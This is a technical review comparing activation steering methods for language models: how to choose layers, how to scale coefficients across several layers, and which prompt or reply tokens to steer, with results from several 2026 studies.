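The largest gains are on Qwen 3B and come entirely from the unit-length variant. With three layers, that variant reached 79.7%, while the standard score gave 61.1%, which is lower than without steering. For conscientiousness, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 of this 36-layer model and reached 51.6%, while the unit-length variant chose layers 33 to 35 and reached 84.9%. A rule or sweep limited to the middle third of the model would have missed layers 33 to 35.

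On Qwen 7B and 32B, no selector changed the result by much more than a percentage point, and random layers did about as well. With 100 test examples per task, differences of a few tenths of a point are probably noise. A coefficient of 1 may have been too weak for these models, in which case the experiment couldn't distinguish good layers from bad ones.

The choice of variant also affects the overall comparison. The paper reports that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 combinations of model and number of layers, tied in one and lost in four. Those counts match the results for the unit-length variant. With the standard score, TopoSteer won seven, tied one and lost seven. But the unit-length variant did worse than the standard score on Llama 8B with one or three layers, so a researcher with a new model has no clear reason to prefer either.

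Yes-or-no questions also split the difference vectors into two clusters. Each vector contains the gap between the activations for "Yes" and "No", and the gap's sign depends on which answer matches the persona. These gaps cancel in the average if both answers match equally often, but the clusters remain, and a long line in the tree has to connect them. TopoSteer therefore reports the longest line's share of the total, so that a user can see whether a single line accounts for most of the score.

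### Choosing a layer for each input

LayerNavigator and TopoSteer choose layers once for each behaviour, but the best layer can vary between prompts. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) demonstrates this with a tiny model whose second layer sets negative numbers to zero, so some information disappears between the layers. For one input, adding the vector at layer 1 raises the behaviour score from 1 to 3, while adding it at layer 2 lowers the score to 0. For another input, adding it at layer 1 lowers the score from 1 to 0, while adding it at layer 2 raises the score to 6.

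They then steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 13 multiple-choice datasets. They measured steerability for each question, which Tan and colleagues defined as the slope of the dose-response curve. On average, a question's best layer was 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. Using the best layer for each question would have raised steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

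Their method, W2S, tries to predict that layer from the prompt:

1. Steer each training question at every layer and label it with the layer where steerability is highest.
2. Turn the question into a vector with an existing text encoder, in the main experiments one from OpenAI.
3. Train a small neural network to predict the label from this vector, leaving out layers that were never best.
4. For each new prompt, steer at the layer that the network predicts.

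Gadgil and colleagues tested both difference-of-means vectors and Learn to Steer, which predicts a separate vector for each input. The baseline is a fixed layer for each behaviour, chosen by a full sweep. The table shows average steerability and the share of inputs that steering moved in the intended direction.

| Model | Vector | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, W2S | Moved as intended, fixed layer | Moved as intended, W2S |
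|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | difference of means | 1.26 | 1.50 | 75.4% | 84.6% |
| | Learn to Steer | 2.10 | 2.36 | 89.9% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B Chat | difference of means | 1.49 | 1.68 | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| | Learn to Steer | 1.89 | 2.07 | 87.5% | 91.8% |

For difference-of-means vectors, W2S raised steerability by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen, well short of the 55% and 86% that perfect layer choices would give. Steerability is measured as a slope, which can be steeper just because the vector is longer at the chosen layer, so the share of inputs moved as intended is better evidence. That share rose by 9 percentage points in Llama but only 2 in Qwen.

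W2S also helped when Gadgil and colleagues added text for or against the behaviour to the prompt, although they had trained the predictor without such text. In some cases, such as narcissism in Qwen, the fixed layer had pushed the model the wrong way on average, and W2S corrected the direction.

The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. On two datasets with free-text answers, covering truthfulness and safety, it was right about the best layer only about 40% to 45% of the time. Steerability still improved in most comparisons, probably because the second- or third-best layer for an input can be better than the fixed layer. These tests compared the probabilities of a prewritten good answer and a prewritten bad one, so they are only indirect evidence about what the steered model writes.

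W2S still requires a layer sweep. With 400 training questions, 32 layers and six non-zero multipliers, labelling takes 76,800 steered runs for each behaviour. Gadgil and colleagues don't count this as extra computation, because choosing a fixed layer also requires a sweep. But choosing a fixed layer requires only an average over questions, and a sweep with 50 questions would take 9,600 runs. After labelling, training takes less than a minute, and each new prompt takes up to a second longer.

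### Following attention to an instruction

In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) use attention instead of the geometry of activations. They built vectors for 512 concepts, covering fears, moods, personas, academic experts and people who love a particular place. For each concept, half of the 400 prompts began with an instruction, such as to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. They assume a later token's activation contains the concept if that token attends strongly to the instruction.

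A layer's concept enrichment score is the share of cases, across prompts and attention heads, in which the token's attention to the instruction is significantly high. The researchers judge significance using a permutation test with 500 random rearrangements and a threshold of 0.01. They then steer the layers with the highest scores.

They tested this ranking on 25 of the 512 concepts by steering either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring layers, trying every possible number of layers. Steering the high-scoring layers succeeded on far more concepts. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, steering every layer except the first, which they always left out, worked best, so selecting layers gave no benefit. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, steering about 70 worked best, and steering roughly half worked about as well.

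The full method steered about 95% of the 512 concepts in the 8-billion-weight model, compared with less than 50% for earlier methods. Steering all layers worked best in that model, so the gain must come from better vectors. Taking activations from the token that attends most to the instruction raised success from 49% to 78%. Training the vector to predict the amount of attention, instead of just whether the instruction was present, raised it above 90%.

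The scores show that models arrange concepts differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were highest at layers 5 to 20. In Llama-3.3-70B, place-lovers and personas had high-scoring layers between 10 and 40 and again between 65 and 75. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, the high scores were in layers near the end.

### When a selector is worth using

Once the researcher has the activations, LayerNavigator and TopoSteer take almost no compute. The main risk is a poor choice of layer. For example, selecting by discriminability alone made Qwen 3B perform worse than it did without steering. A selector is therefore more useful for shortlisting layers than for making the final choice.

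Even a full sweep is quick with multiple-choice questions, because each test takes one pass through the model and needs no judge. *TopoSteer* compares its standard score with W2S-Multi, which tests candidate layers on labelled prompts and then chooses several layers for each input. Averaged over the five models, W2S-Multi took 15.9 minutes for all six tasks and reached 81.3%, while TopoSteer took 8.4 minutes and reached 78.9%. Saving seven or eight minutes is rarely worth losing 2.4 percentage points. TopoSteer's unit-length variant averages 81.5% over the same settings, but its advantage comes mostly from Qwen 3B and was apparent only from the test results.

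Free-text answers change the calculation. The numbers below assume a 32-layer model, five coefficients and 50 prompts per setting.

| Search | Layers tested | Answers to generate and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer | 32 | 8,000 |
| Layers 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20, then the four nearest neighbours of the best | 9 | 2,250 |
| A selector's top three layers | 3 | 750 |
| A selector's top three, plus two from the range that usually works | 5 | 1,250 |

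For one behaviour, using a selector and testing two extra layers as a precaution requires 1,000 fewer answers than the short sweep, a modest gain given the risk of missing the best layer. For 20 behaviours, it requires 20,000 fewer answers, and the researcher can run a full sweep on one or two of the behaviours to check that the selector works on that model.

Narrowing the candidates helps most when choosing several layers together. Going from 32 layers to five reduces the number of pairs from 496 to 10, and the number of sets of three from 4,960 to 10. W2S instead suits a researcher who has the compute to run the full sweep once and will then steer the same behaviour on many varied prompts.

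## Steering one layer or several

Steering several layers instead of one makes the intervention stronger, often by more than the researcher intends. The added vectors accumulate in the residual stream, so if the code adds vectors at layers 13, 15 and 17, layer 18 receives the sum of all three, plus any changes they caused in the outputs of the layers in between.

Gadgil and colleagues prefer single-layer steering because it takes less computation, has fewer settings to tune and avoids interactions between interventions. The main argument for steering several layers is that later layers can undo an addition made at only one layer, as seems to have happened in *Stories in Space*.

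### How the vectors add up

Suppose the code adds $K$ vectors of length 1, and the average cosine between two of them is $r$. In the squared length of the sum, each vector contributes 1 and each of the $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs contributes $r$ on average, so

$$\Bigl\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{K} v_i\Bigr\rVert=\sqrt{K+K(K-1)\,r}.$$

The sum of four orthogonal unit vectors has length 2. If the vectors instead have an average pairwise cosine of 0.9, the sum has length of about 3.85, close to the 4 that identical vectors would give. Dividing the coefficient by $\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of vectors, therefore keeps the total length constant only when the vectors are orthogonal.

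| Layers steered | Sum, $r=0$ | Sum, $r=0.65$ | Sum, $r=0.9$ | After dividing by $\sqrt K$, $r=0.65$ | After dividing by $\sqrt K$, $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.82 | 1.95 | 1.28 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.85 | 1.72 | 1.92 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 6.66 | 7.64 | 2.36 | 2.70 |

Difference-of-means vectors from neighbouring layers are usually related. Each layer only adds its output to the residual stream, so a layer's vector equals the previous layer's vector plus the average difference in that output. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, measured the similarity in two 32-layer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B. Between layers 13 and 19, where steering worked best, the average cosine similarity was 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya, and some neighbouring layers reached 0.92 and 0.85 respectively.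 Vectors from early layers were nearly perpendicular to one another.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) describes a different pattern for persona vectors. Their direction changes gradually through the early layers, then turns sharply after one attention output, at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. Vectors from two layers may be similar if both layers are on the same side of the turn, but not if the turn falls between them. Computing the cosines between the vectors in use is therefore worthwhile, and it requires no further runs of the model.

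### Keeping the total under control

The simplest remedy is a smaller coefficient. Dividing the coefficient by the length of the sum of the vectors, instead of by $\sqrt K$, gives a total of the intended length. Dividing by $K$ doesn't require knowing the cosines between the vectors and ensures that the total never exceeds the length of a single vector, but for four unrelated vectors the total is only half the intended length.

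Another remedy is to add the full vector only at the first steered layer, and at each later layer add just the increment, the difference between its vector and the previous one. With three layers, the additions are

$$v_1+(v_2-v_1)+(v_3-v_2)=v_3,$$

so the stream ends up with one full-strength vector instead of three.

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, used increments to make Qwen2.5-7B answer in occupational roles, such as a lawyer or an athlete. They steered layers 19 to 21, where the typical activation norms were 102, 121 and 150, so at a relative strength of 0.3 the target lengths were about 31, 36 and 45. If the three vectors pointed in the same direction, the increments would have lengths of 31, 6 and 9. Adding all three vectors at their full target lengths would instead give a total of 112, a relative strength of 0.75 at layer 21.

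Steering this way raised the share of answers that were coherent and fully in role from 9.3% to 32.0%, while random vectors of the same size had no clear effect. The experiment shows that increments can work, but not that three layers are better than one, because the main tests on Qwen used only this set of layers.

Adding increments can still overshoot. If a layer responds to the added vector as it does to real examples of the behaviour, it adds the increment itself, and the steering code then adds it again. The total is exact only if the layers between one steering addition and the next leave the vector unchanged.

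A third remedy is to recompute the vectors after each injection. *TopoSteer* includes a sequential version of its method that steers one layer, runs all the examples through the steered model, computes new vectors and layer scores, and then chooses the next layer. Steering three layers this way takes three rounds of extraction instead of one.

Recomputing did not consistently help. The experiments compared the sequential version with steering all the chosen layers at once, using five models and five ways of selecting layers. With two layers, the sequential version scored lower in 20 of the 25 comparisons. With three layers, it scored higher in 13 and lower in 12, and the average change was −0.2 percentage points.

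One likely reason is that the first injection shifts both the examples that match the persona and those that don't. The shift cancels when the method subtracts one set's average from the other's, so the second vector changes only as far as later layers respond differently to the two sets. Recomputing the second vector this way therefore doesn't remove what the first has already supplied. Steering only the examples that don't match the persona would measure the gap that remains.

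### Steering every layer

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) compared steering one layer with steering all of them. They trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights, for three writing styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic, sophisticated language. Their steering vector for each layer is the average rate at which that layer's activation changes as the adapter's strength rises from zero. They tested each style alone and in combination with the others, and used classifiers to measure adherence, the share of outputs that showed the intended style.

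| Model | Adherence, one layer | Adherence, all layers | Effective number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 81.2% | 7.4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% | 20.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.5% | 35.4% | 11.1 |

These figures are for a version of the method that adds correction terms for combining styles. Without the corrections the pattern was the same, with a large gain on Qwen, a small one on Gemma and a loss on Mistral.

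The effect varied widely between styles. About three quarters of Mistral's average loss came from analogies, where adherence fell from 16.6% to 0.3%. Its other two changes were within the margin of error. In Gemma, adherence rose from 35.4% to 45.6% for sophisticated language and fell slightly for bullet points. Analogies almost never appeared in Gemma's output with either method.

The last column shows how evenly the steering is spread. If $p_\ell$ is layer $\ell$'s share of the total squared length of the vectors, the effective number of layers is

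$$P=\frac{1}{\sum_\ell p_\ell^2}.$$

The measure is 10 for ten equally long vectors and close to 1 when one vector is much longer than all the others. By this measure, all-layer steering of Qwen was concentrated in relatively few layers. The measure doesn't explain the results, since Gemma had the most even spread and gained slightly, while Mistral was between Gemma and Qwen and lost. It also doesn't measure the total length of the vectors or the angles between them.

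The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding layers. The all-layer vectors came from different adapters than the single-layer ones, and Kunda and colleagues don't report equalising the total steering strength. They also chose the single layer by how well it separated the activations, not by how well steering worked there. Part of Qwen's gain could therefore come from a poor choice of single layer or from stronger steering, and Mistral's loss could come from steering too strongly.

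#### When the coefficient decides the result

Nelwan and Wicaksono tested this directly with two coefficient schedules. Each steered layer has a coefficient of 1 in the first schedule and $1/\sqrt K$ in the second, where $K$ is the number of layers steered. They used yes-or-no questions about six persona traits, such as conscientiousness and a desire to create allies, and measured how much steering raised the probability of the answer that matches the trait. The table gives the average change in Llama, in percentage points. For one and four layers, they chose the layers with the best average effect when steered alone.

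| Layers steered | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient $1/\sqrt K$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7.8 | +7.8 |
| 4 | −4.0 | +10.1 |
| All 32 | −26.2 | +9.2 |

With a coefficient of 1, steering all 32 layers reduced the probability of the intended answer and ruined the text for several traits. Smaller coefficients increased that probability instead, so the main problem was the strength of the steering rather than the number of layers. The coefficient affected fluency just as much. With four layers, perplexity rose by about 143 points at a coefficient of 1 but by only 3 with the smaller coefficients.

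Aya hardly responded to steering at all 32 layers under either schedule, changing by about a point at most.

### Steering a selected group of layers

Leaving out layers where steering does harm can matter as much as reducing the coefficient. Pan, Wu and colleagues showed this in *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) with individual neurons, the values inside each feed-forward network just before its output. In Qwen2.5-3B, they found the 500 neurons per layer that were most active on each subject in MMLU-Pro. They multiplied the top 100 by 1.5 and the other 400 by 1.2, first at one layer at a time and then at many.

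Without steering, accuracy was 31.56%. Editing all 36 layers lowered it to 29.41%, while editing only the 21 layers that had each improved accuracy on separate validation questions raised it to 32.92%. When edited alone, the other 15 layers either did not help or lowered accuracy.

The gains from the selected layers were clearly not additive. Editing the best single layer, layer 18, raised validation accuracy by 1.17 points, while editing all 21 together raised test accuracy by 1.36. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different questions, but the other 20 layers seem to have contributed little. Editing all 21 also helped some subjects and hurt others, with effects ranging from a gain of 5.3 points in chemistry to a loss of 5.0 in philosophy. When Pan and colleagues applied the same fixed method to Qwen3-8B, the average gain was only 0.45 points.

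Multiplying neuron activations differs from adding a vector because it amplifies what the model already computes on each question. The result is still relevant to steering vectors as evidence that steering each layer alone helps identify which layers to leave out. It doesn't separate the effect of editing more layers from the effect of a stronger overall edit, since editing 36 layers changes more neurons than editing 21.

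*PIVOT* (2026) found a clearer advantage for several layers when steering a model towards particular tutoring moves. Steering every other layer from 6 to 28 worked better than steering layer 20 alone for every move tested. The researchers then removed the early, middle or late layers from the trained set, and removing the early ones (6 to 12) reduced performance the most. This makes layer 20 a doubtful baseline, since a single earlier layer might have worked better. But they had trained the vectors together, so removing a group doesn't show how well the remaining layers would work if trained without it.

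### Choosing the number of layers for each input

The right number of layers can vary between prompts. Nelwan and Wicaksono's main contribution is W2S-Multi, which extends W2S to decide how many layers to steer for each prompt:

1. Train a small network on single-layer results, as in W2S, but have it rank all the layers instead of predicting only the best one.
2. Train a classifier to predict whether the correct answer, meaning the one that matches the trait, is "Yes" or "No".
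3. For a new question, steer the top layer, then the top two, and so on, and measure the effect on the predicted answer each time.
4. Stop when another layer adds less than 0.1 percentage points, or when "Yes" and "No" together lose too much probability. Then use the number of layers with the largest effect.

The limit is five layers, or three if the unsteered model gives the predicted answer a probability below one half.

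To test the ranking separately from the stopping rule, they compared several ways of choosing exactly three layers, all with a coefficient of 1. The table gives the gain in percentage points, averaged over the six traits. It covers only questions where the unsteered probability of the correct answer was below 0.99, since the others had almost no room to improve.

| How the three layers were chosen | Llama | Aya |
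|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator, same layers for every question | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| Best fixed set on the training questions | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| W2S-Multi's ranking for each question | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Two fixed sets, one for predicted "Yes" and one for "No" | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Best set for each question, using the correct answer | 32.5 | 21.7 |

W2S-Multi did much better than LayerNavigator, but two fixed sets of layers matched W2S-Multi in Llama and beat it in Aya. Most of W2S-Multi's practical benefit therefore comes from predicting the answer, not from ranking the layers separately for each question.

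The reason is partly specific to this test. The answer that matches the trait is "Yes" for some questions and "No" for others. A conscientious person, for example, would agree that tidiness is important but deny being irresponsible. Steering a fixed set of layers often pushed Llama towards "Yes" in both cases, and adding layers made this worse. Averaged across both models and both schedules, steering the best layer corrected 140 wrong answers and spoiled 12 right ones, while steering the best five corrected 228 and spoiled 249. Switching between sets of layers according to the predicted answer avoids much of this damage, but most free-text behaviours have no equivalent of a predicted "Yes" or "No".

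Finding the two fixed sets by trying every combination took 155 times as many steered runs as training W2S-Multi. With the same number of runs, the fixed sets still won all 12 comparisons in Aya but lost 8 of 12 in Llama.

The stopping rule used an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya. Across all test questions, it gained 8.8 points, compared with 8.6 for always steering three layers. It also reduced severe fluency failures from five to two, but all of these failures involved one trait in Llama, the desire to create allies. For that trait, the gain at a coefficient of 1 fell from 15.9 to 10.6 points. For the other traits, using fewer layers made little difference to fluency or the gain.

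Some questions don't benefit from a third layer. In a third of the best three-layer sets for Llama and 61% of those for Aya, one layer was very early in the model and had almost no effect. These early layers added no more than 0.15 points on average, while a third layer from the middle of the model added 7 to 8.

The result was weaker for written explanations, which a judge model rated on how strongly they endorsed the persona. Steering raised this rating in both models, but in Llama the layers chosen by W2S-Multi had no significant advantage over LayerNavigator's, despite the large difference in yes-or-no answers.

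### Comparing one layer with several at equal strength

None of these comparisons shows that steering several layers works better than steering one at the same total strength. When W2S-Multi steered one, two and three layers in Llama with a coefficient of 1, the average gain over all questions was 9.4, 14.2 and 16.6 points, respectively. But three vectors of equal length with an average pairwise cosine of 0.65 add up to a vector 2.6 times as long as each one. A fair test would also steer the best single layer with a coefficient of about 2.6, but the study used only its two coefficient schedules.

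The $1/\sqrt K$ schedule narrows the difference, but the sum of the same three vectors is still 1.5 times as long as one vector. In Llama, the smaller coefficients reduced the gain from steering three layers by about a quarter, so at least part of the original advantage came from stronger steering.

Using the same number of layers and the same coefficient doesn't guarantee equally strong steering either. W2S-Multi and LayerNavigator can choose different layers, and one method's raw vectors may be longer or point in more similar directions than the other's. Nelwan and Wicaksono are right that the number of layers and the coefficient can't explain the difference between the two methods, but the total length of the added vectors might.

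If steering several layers scores higher than steering one, but the total strength also differs, the researcher can't tell whether the extra layers helped or the single layer needed a larger coefficient. A lower score is just as ambiguous, because the same layers may work well at a smaller coefficient, as they did in Llama.

It is better to sweep the coefficient separately for each set-up, then compare target scores at the same coherence. Equalising the summed length helps but isn't enough, because the same vector usually has a higher relative strength at an early layer, and more layers can then amplify or cancel it. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses one grid of coefficients for single layers, groups of neighbouring layers and all layers. Such a grid needs values low enough for all-layer steering and high enough for a single layer.

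*TopoSteer* reports only small changes in MMLU scores after steering, but it averages the results from steering one, two and three layers, so a loss of capability that appears only with three layers would look smaller than it is.

For a new behaviour, it makes sense to tune a single layer first and add a second only if the output becomes incoherent before the behaviour is strong enough. The researcher should then lower both coefficients, sweep them again, and keep the second layer only if it raises the target score at the same coherence.

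## Steering the prompt, the output or both

After choosing the layers, a researcher must choose which tokens to apply the vector to. The usual options are all prompt tokens, the last prompt token, all generated tokens, all tokens, or a few tokens of the chat template. The chat template is the fixed text that software puts around each message, such as the markers that open and close a turn and the word that marks the start of the model's reply.

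### What each option reaches

Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens and, during prefill, the code adds a vector to the last token's residual stream just before layer 13 of a 32-layer model. The model predicts the first token of the reply from that stream, so the vector affects this prediction directly. Layers 13 to 32 also compute token 20's keys and values from the changed stream and store them in the key-value cache. The cache entries from layers 1 to 12 don't change.

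The code adds nothing more during decoding. The first reply token enters the model as token 21 with an unsteered residual stream, and the change affects it only through its attention to token 20 at layers 13 to 32. If the code had steered token 5 instead, the change would also have reached tokens 6 to 20 through attention during prefill and altered their cache entries.

Steering only generated tokens doesn't change prefill, so the cached prompt and the prediction of the first reply token are the same as without steering. The code adds the vector to that token when it enters the model, so the second reply token is the earliest one that steering can change.

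| Tokens steered | Vector added in prefill | Vector added in decoding | Effect on the first reply token | Effect on later reply tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | to every token | never | direct and through attention | through attention |
| Last prompt token | to the last token | never | direct | through attention |
| All generated tokens | never | to every new token | none | direct and through attention |
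| All tokens | to every token | to every new token | direct and through attention | direct and through attention |
| Chosen template tokens | to those tokens | never | direct only if they include the last prompt token | through attention |

A steered token can influence later ones through attention in two ways. Its changed key can attract more or less attention, or its changed value can carry different content. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) separates the two for refusal. At each step, the researchers ran the model without steering, stored its attention weights, and reused them in a steered run. This hardly weakened the steering, so most of the effect that passes through attention must come from the changed values. Removing only the vector's direct contribution to the values weakened steering 73.4% as much as freezing the values completely.

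### Code that steers "every forward pass"

Most steering code attaches a function, called a hook, to a layer, and the hook runs whenever the layer does. With a key-value cache, the first forward pass processes the whole prompt and each later pass processes one new token. A hook that adds the vector at every position therefore steers both the prompt and the reply. A hook that changes only the last position in each pass steers the last prompt token and then every generated token, a combination missing from the table above.

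With the cache off, each pass reprocesses the whole text, so the last-position hook steers only the newest token, and earlier reply tokens are recomputed without steering. In a conversation, the model's earlier replies stay steered if the software keeps the cache between turns. If it rebuilds the cache, those replies become part of the prompt, and code that steers only generated tokens will skip them.

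Descriptions of steering methods often leave unclear whether the vector is added to the prompt, the output or both. *From Behavior to Mechanism* describes adding the vector at every token position during generation, which may or may not include the prompt. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* explicitly defines one mode that steers all tokens, including the prompt, and another that steers only generated tokens. It selects the mode together with the layer and coefficient.

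A simple check is to count how many positions the hook changes in each forward pass. For a 20-token prompt with the key-value cache on, the counts should be 20, 1, 1 and so on when steering all tokens, 0, 1, 1 and so on when steering only generated tokens, and 1, 0, 0 and so on when steering only the last prompt token.

### Why one coefficient cannot compare positions

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, the breaking point varied more than tenfold with the token positions steered. In both Gemma and Llama, it was 3 for all tokens and 5 for all prompt tokens. For the last prompt token alone or the generated tokens alone, it was 50 in Gemma and 80 in Llama.

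A comparison at a coefficient of 4 would therefore make prompt steering look effective and the last two options look ineffective, although those two may only need a larger coefficient.

Prompt steering probably has a low limit partly because it disturbs the model's record of the question, which output steering leaves intact. The damage from prompt steering and output steering also seems to compound. At a coefficient of 3, prompt steering is at 60% of its limit and output steering is at 4% to 6%, yet together they break most outputs. The limits are round numbers that the researchers chose by experiment, so rounding could explain part of this gap. The coefficients multiply raw difference-of-means vectors, so the ratios between positions are more useful to other researchers than the values themselves.

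The outputs were only 32 tokens long. Damage from output steering can build up as steered tokens fill the context, so a coefficient just below 50 or 80 may still ruin a reply of several hundred tokens.

Token position matters much less when the coefficient is chosen separately for each option. Heyman and Vandeputte compared steering only the reply with steering both the question and the reply, choosing the coefficient in each case so that average coherence was 80 out of 100. Each vector had the same coefficient at every steered token. They tested two kinds of vector. One was trained to make replies written under an instruction to show the trait more likely, and the other to reproduce the activations that the instruction causes. The table gives average trait scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

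| Training goal | Tokens steered | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the replies more likely | reply | 64.8 | 87.7 | 70.9 |
| | question and reply | 72.5 | 88.4 | 69.5 |
| Reproduce the activations | reply | 78.1 | 87.9 | 73.5 |
| | question and reply | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |

The two positions were within two points of each other, apart from one gap of nearly eight points. In the smallest model, the training goal made a larger difference than the position.

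### Vectors trained for a few prompt tokens

Trained steering vectors usually act on every token of the prompt and reply. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained vectors for a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt. Their preferred version steers the first two and the last two. In Gemma's chat template, these are the marker that opens the text, the marker that opens the user's turn, the word "model" and the line break after it, so the vector is never added to the words of the question.

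Earlier methods trained the direction and then searched for a coefficient, which meant generating hundreds of replies for each vector. Bao and colleagues train both together. Each of the 72 training examples for a concept pairs a neutral instruction with a reply that includes the concept, and training makes that reply more likely. One training step changes the added vector by

$$\Delta(\alpha v)=(\Delta\alpha)\,v+\alpha\,(\Delta v)+(\Delta\alpha)(\Delta v).$$

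If the coefficient changes too slowly, the first and third terms become negligible and only the direction learns. To keep all three terms at a useful size in models of any width, the researchers set

$$\alpha_0=\beta\sqrt n,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(v_0)=\frac{\lambda}{n},\qquad \eta_\alpha\propto\sqrt n,\qquad \eta_v\propto\frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of entries in the residual stream, $\alpha_0$ is the starting coefficient, $\mathrm{Var}(v_0)$ is the variance of the direction's starting entries, and $\eta_\alpha$ and $\eta_v$ are the learning rates. The entries of the added vector then start at a typical size of $\beta\sqrt\lambda$, whatever the value of $n$. You still have to search for good values of $\beta$, $\lambda$ and the learning rates, but one search per model and layer is enough for all later vectors.

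#### Which prompt tokens work best

The researchers first compared positions on ten concepts per model. A judge model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean. Each cell below gives the best overall score and then the best concept score. The two may come from different training settings.

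| Tokens steered | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.65, 0.97 | 0.86, 1.17 | 0.93, 1.27 |
| All prompt tokens | 0.54, 1.12 | 0.71, 1.41 | 0.88, 1.58 |
| First four | 0.59, 0.63 | 0.73, 0.85 | 0.94, 0.97 |
| Last four | 0.69, 0.83 | 0.77, 1.03 | 1.08, 1.24 |
| First two and last two | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.92, 1.14 | 1.16, 1.33 |
| First four and last four | 0.69, 0.85 | 0.89, 1.09 | 1.13, 1.30 |

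Steering the whole prompt made the concept appear most strongly in the output but gave the lowest overall scores in the table, which fits its low breaking point. Steering tokens at the end of the prompt worked better than steering tokens at the start, and splitting the same number of tokens between both ends worked best. Steering eight tokens instead of four did not improve the overall score.

Bao and colleagues trained the coefficient jointly for both kinds of vector on the larger AxBench test, which had 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen. Steering four tokens instead of all of them raised the overall score from 0.74 to 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.82 to 0.86 in Gemma-2-9B and from 0.92 to 1.05 in Qwen. Difference-of-means vectors scored only about 0.3 in the two Gemma models, so how the vector was made affected the score there far more than which tokens were steered.

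#### What happens to capability

The researchers then gave the steered models grade-school arithmetic problems. Each prompt contained five worked examples and was about 1,000 tokens long, whereas the prompts used to compare positions were roughly 13 to 21 tokens long.

| Steering | Gemma-2-2B: accuracy, concept score | Gemma-2-9B: accuracy, concept score | Qwen2.5-32B: accuracy, concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
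| None | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| All tokens | 10.7%, 1.18 | 8.6%, 0.96 | 6.6%, 1.02 |
| Four prompt tokens | 50.5%, 0.33 | 68.4%, 0.51 | 78.2%, 1.02 |
| Written instruction instead of a vector | 61.0%, 1.12 | 88.6%, 1.33 | 93.4%, 1.55 |

The Qwen result is strong evidence for prompt-only steering, because the concept appeared equally strongly with both kinds of vector, but accuracy was 78% with prompt-only steering and 7% with the alternative. In the Gemma models, the concept appeared much less when only four tokens of a long prompt were steered, so part of their better arithmetic comes from weaker steering. A written instruction kept accuracy higher than either vector did in all three models. It also produced the concept most strongly, except in Gemma-2-2B, where steering all tokens scored slightly higher.

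Lowering the coefficient also protects capability. With full-sequence steering at half strength, accuracy rose to 75.2% in Gemma-2-9B and 82.0% in Qwen, above the four-token results. But half strength was too weak when the prompt told the model to avoid the concept. The overall score on such prompts was 0.12 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.15 in Qwen, compared with 0.58 and 0.71 for the four-token vectors. Full-sequence steering at full strength scored highest on these prompts, at 0.79 and 0.91.

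Attention patterns may explain why full-sequence steering does so much damage. In a case study of one question and one concept in Gemma-2-2B, three of the eight attention heads at layer 11 almost stopped attending to the question under full-sequence steering and focused on the opening marker instead. The four-token vector left the attention pattern largely intact. This is compatible with the refusal experiment, since the changed values may produce the intended effect while the changed attention weights cause much of the harm.

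Vectors trained for all tokens had a cosine similarity below 0.25 with vectors trained for four tokens, so a researcher who changes the token position may need to retrain the vector as well as retune the coefficient.

### Editing the cache once

Another way to steer the prompt is to let the model process it normally and then change what it has stored. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, do this at one token in every layer:

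$$K_\ell^*=K_\ell+c^kS_\ell^k,\qquad V_\ell^*=V_\ell+c^vS_\ell^v.$$

Here $K_\ell$ and $V_\ell$ are the token's stored key and value at layer $\ell$, and $c^k$ and $c^v$ are separate coefficients. $S_\ell^k$ and $S_\ell^v$ are difference-of-means vectors computed from keys and values instead of the residual stream. The researchers used these vectors to make small models reason step by step. The positive prompts contained examples with worked reasoning, and the negative prompts contained the same examples with only the answers.

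The method worked best when it edited the token from which the vectors came, usually the last one in the chat template. But the model normally predicts the first reply token in the same pass that stores this token's keys and values, so editing them afterwards cannot affect that prediction. The method therefore adds a neutral token, such as a line break, to the end of the prompt and edits the cache of the token before it. The model then processes the added token and begins its reply from there.

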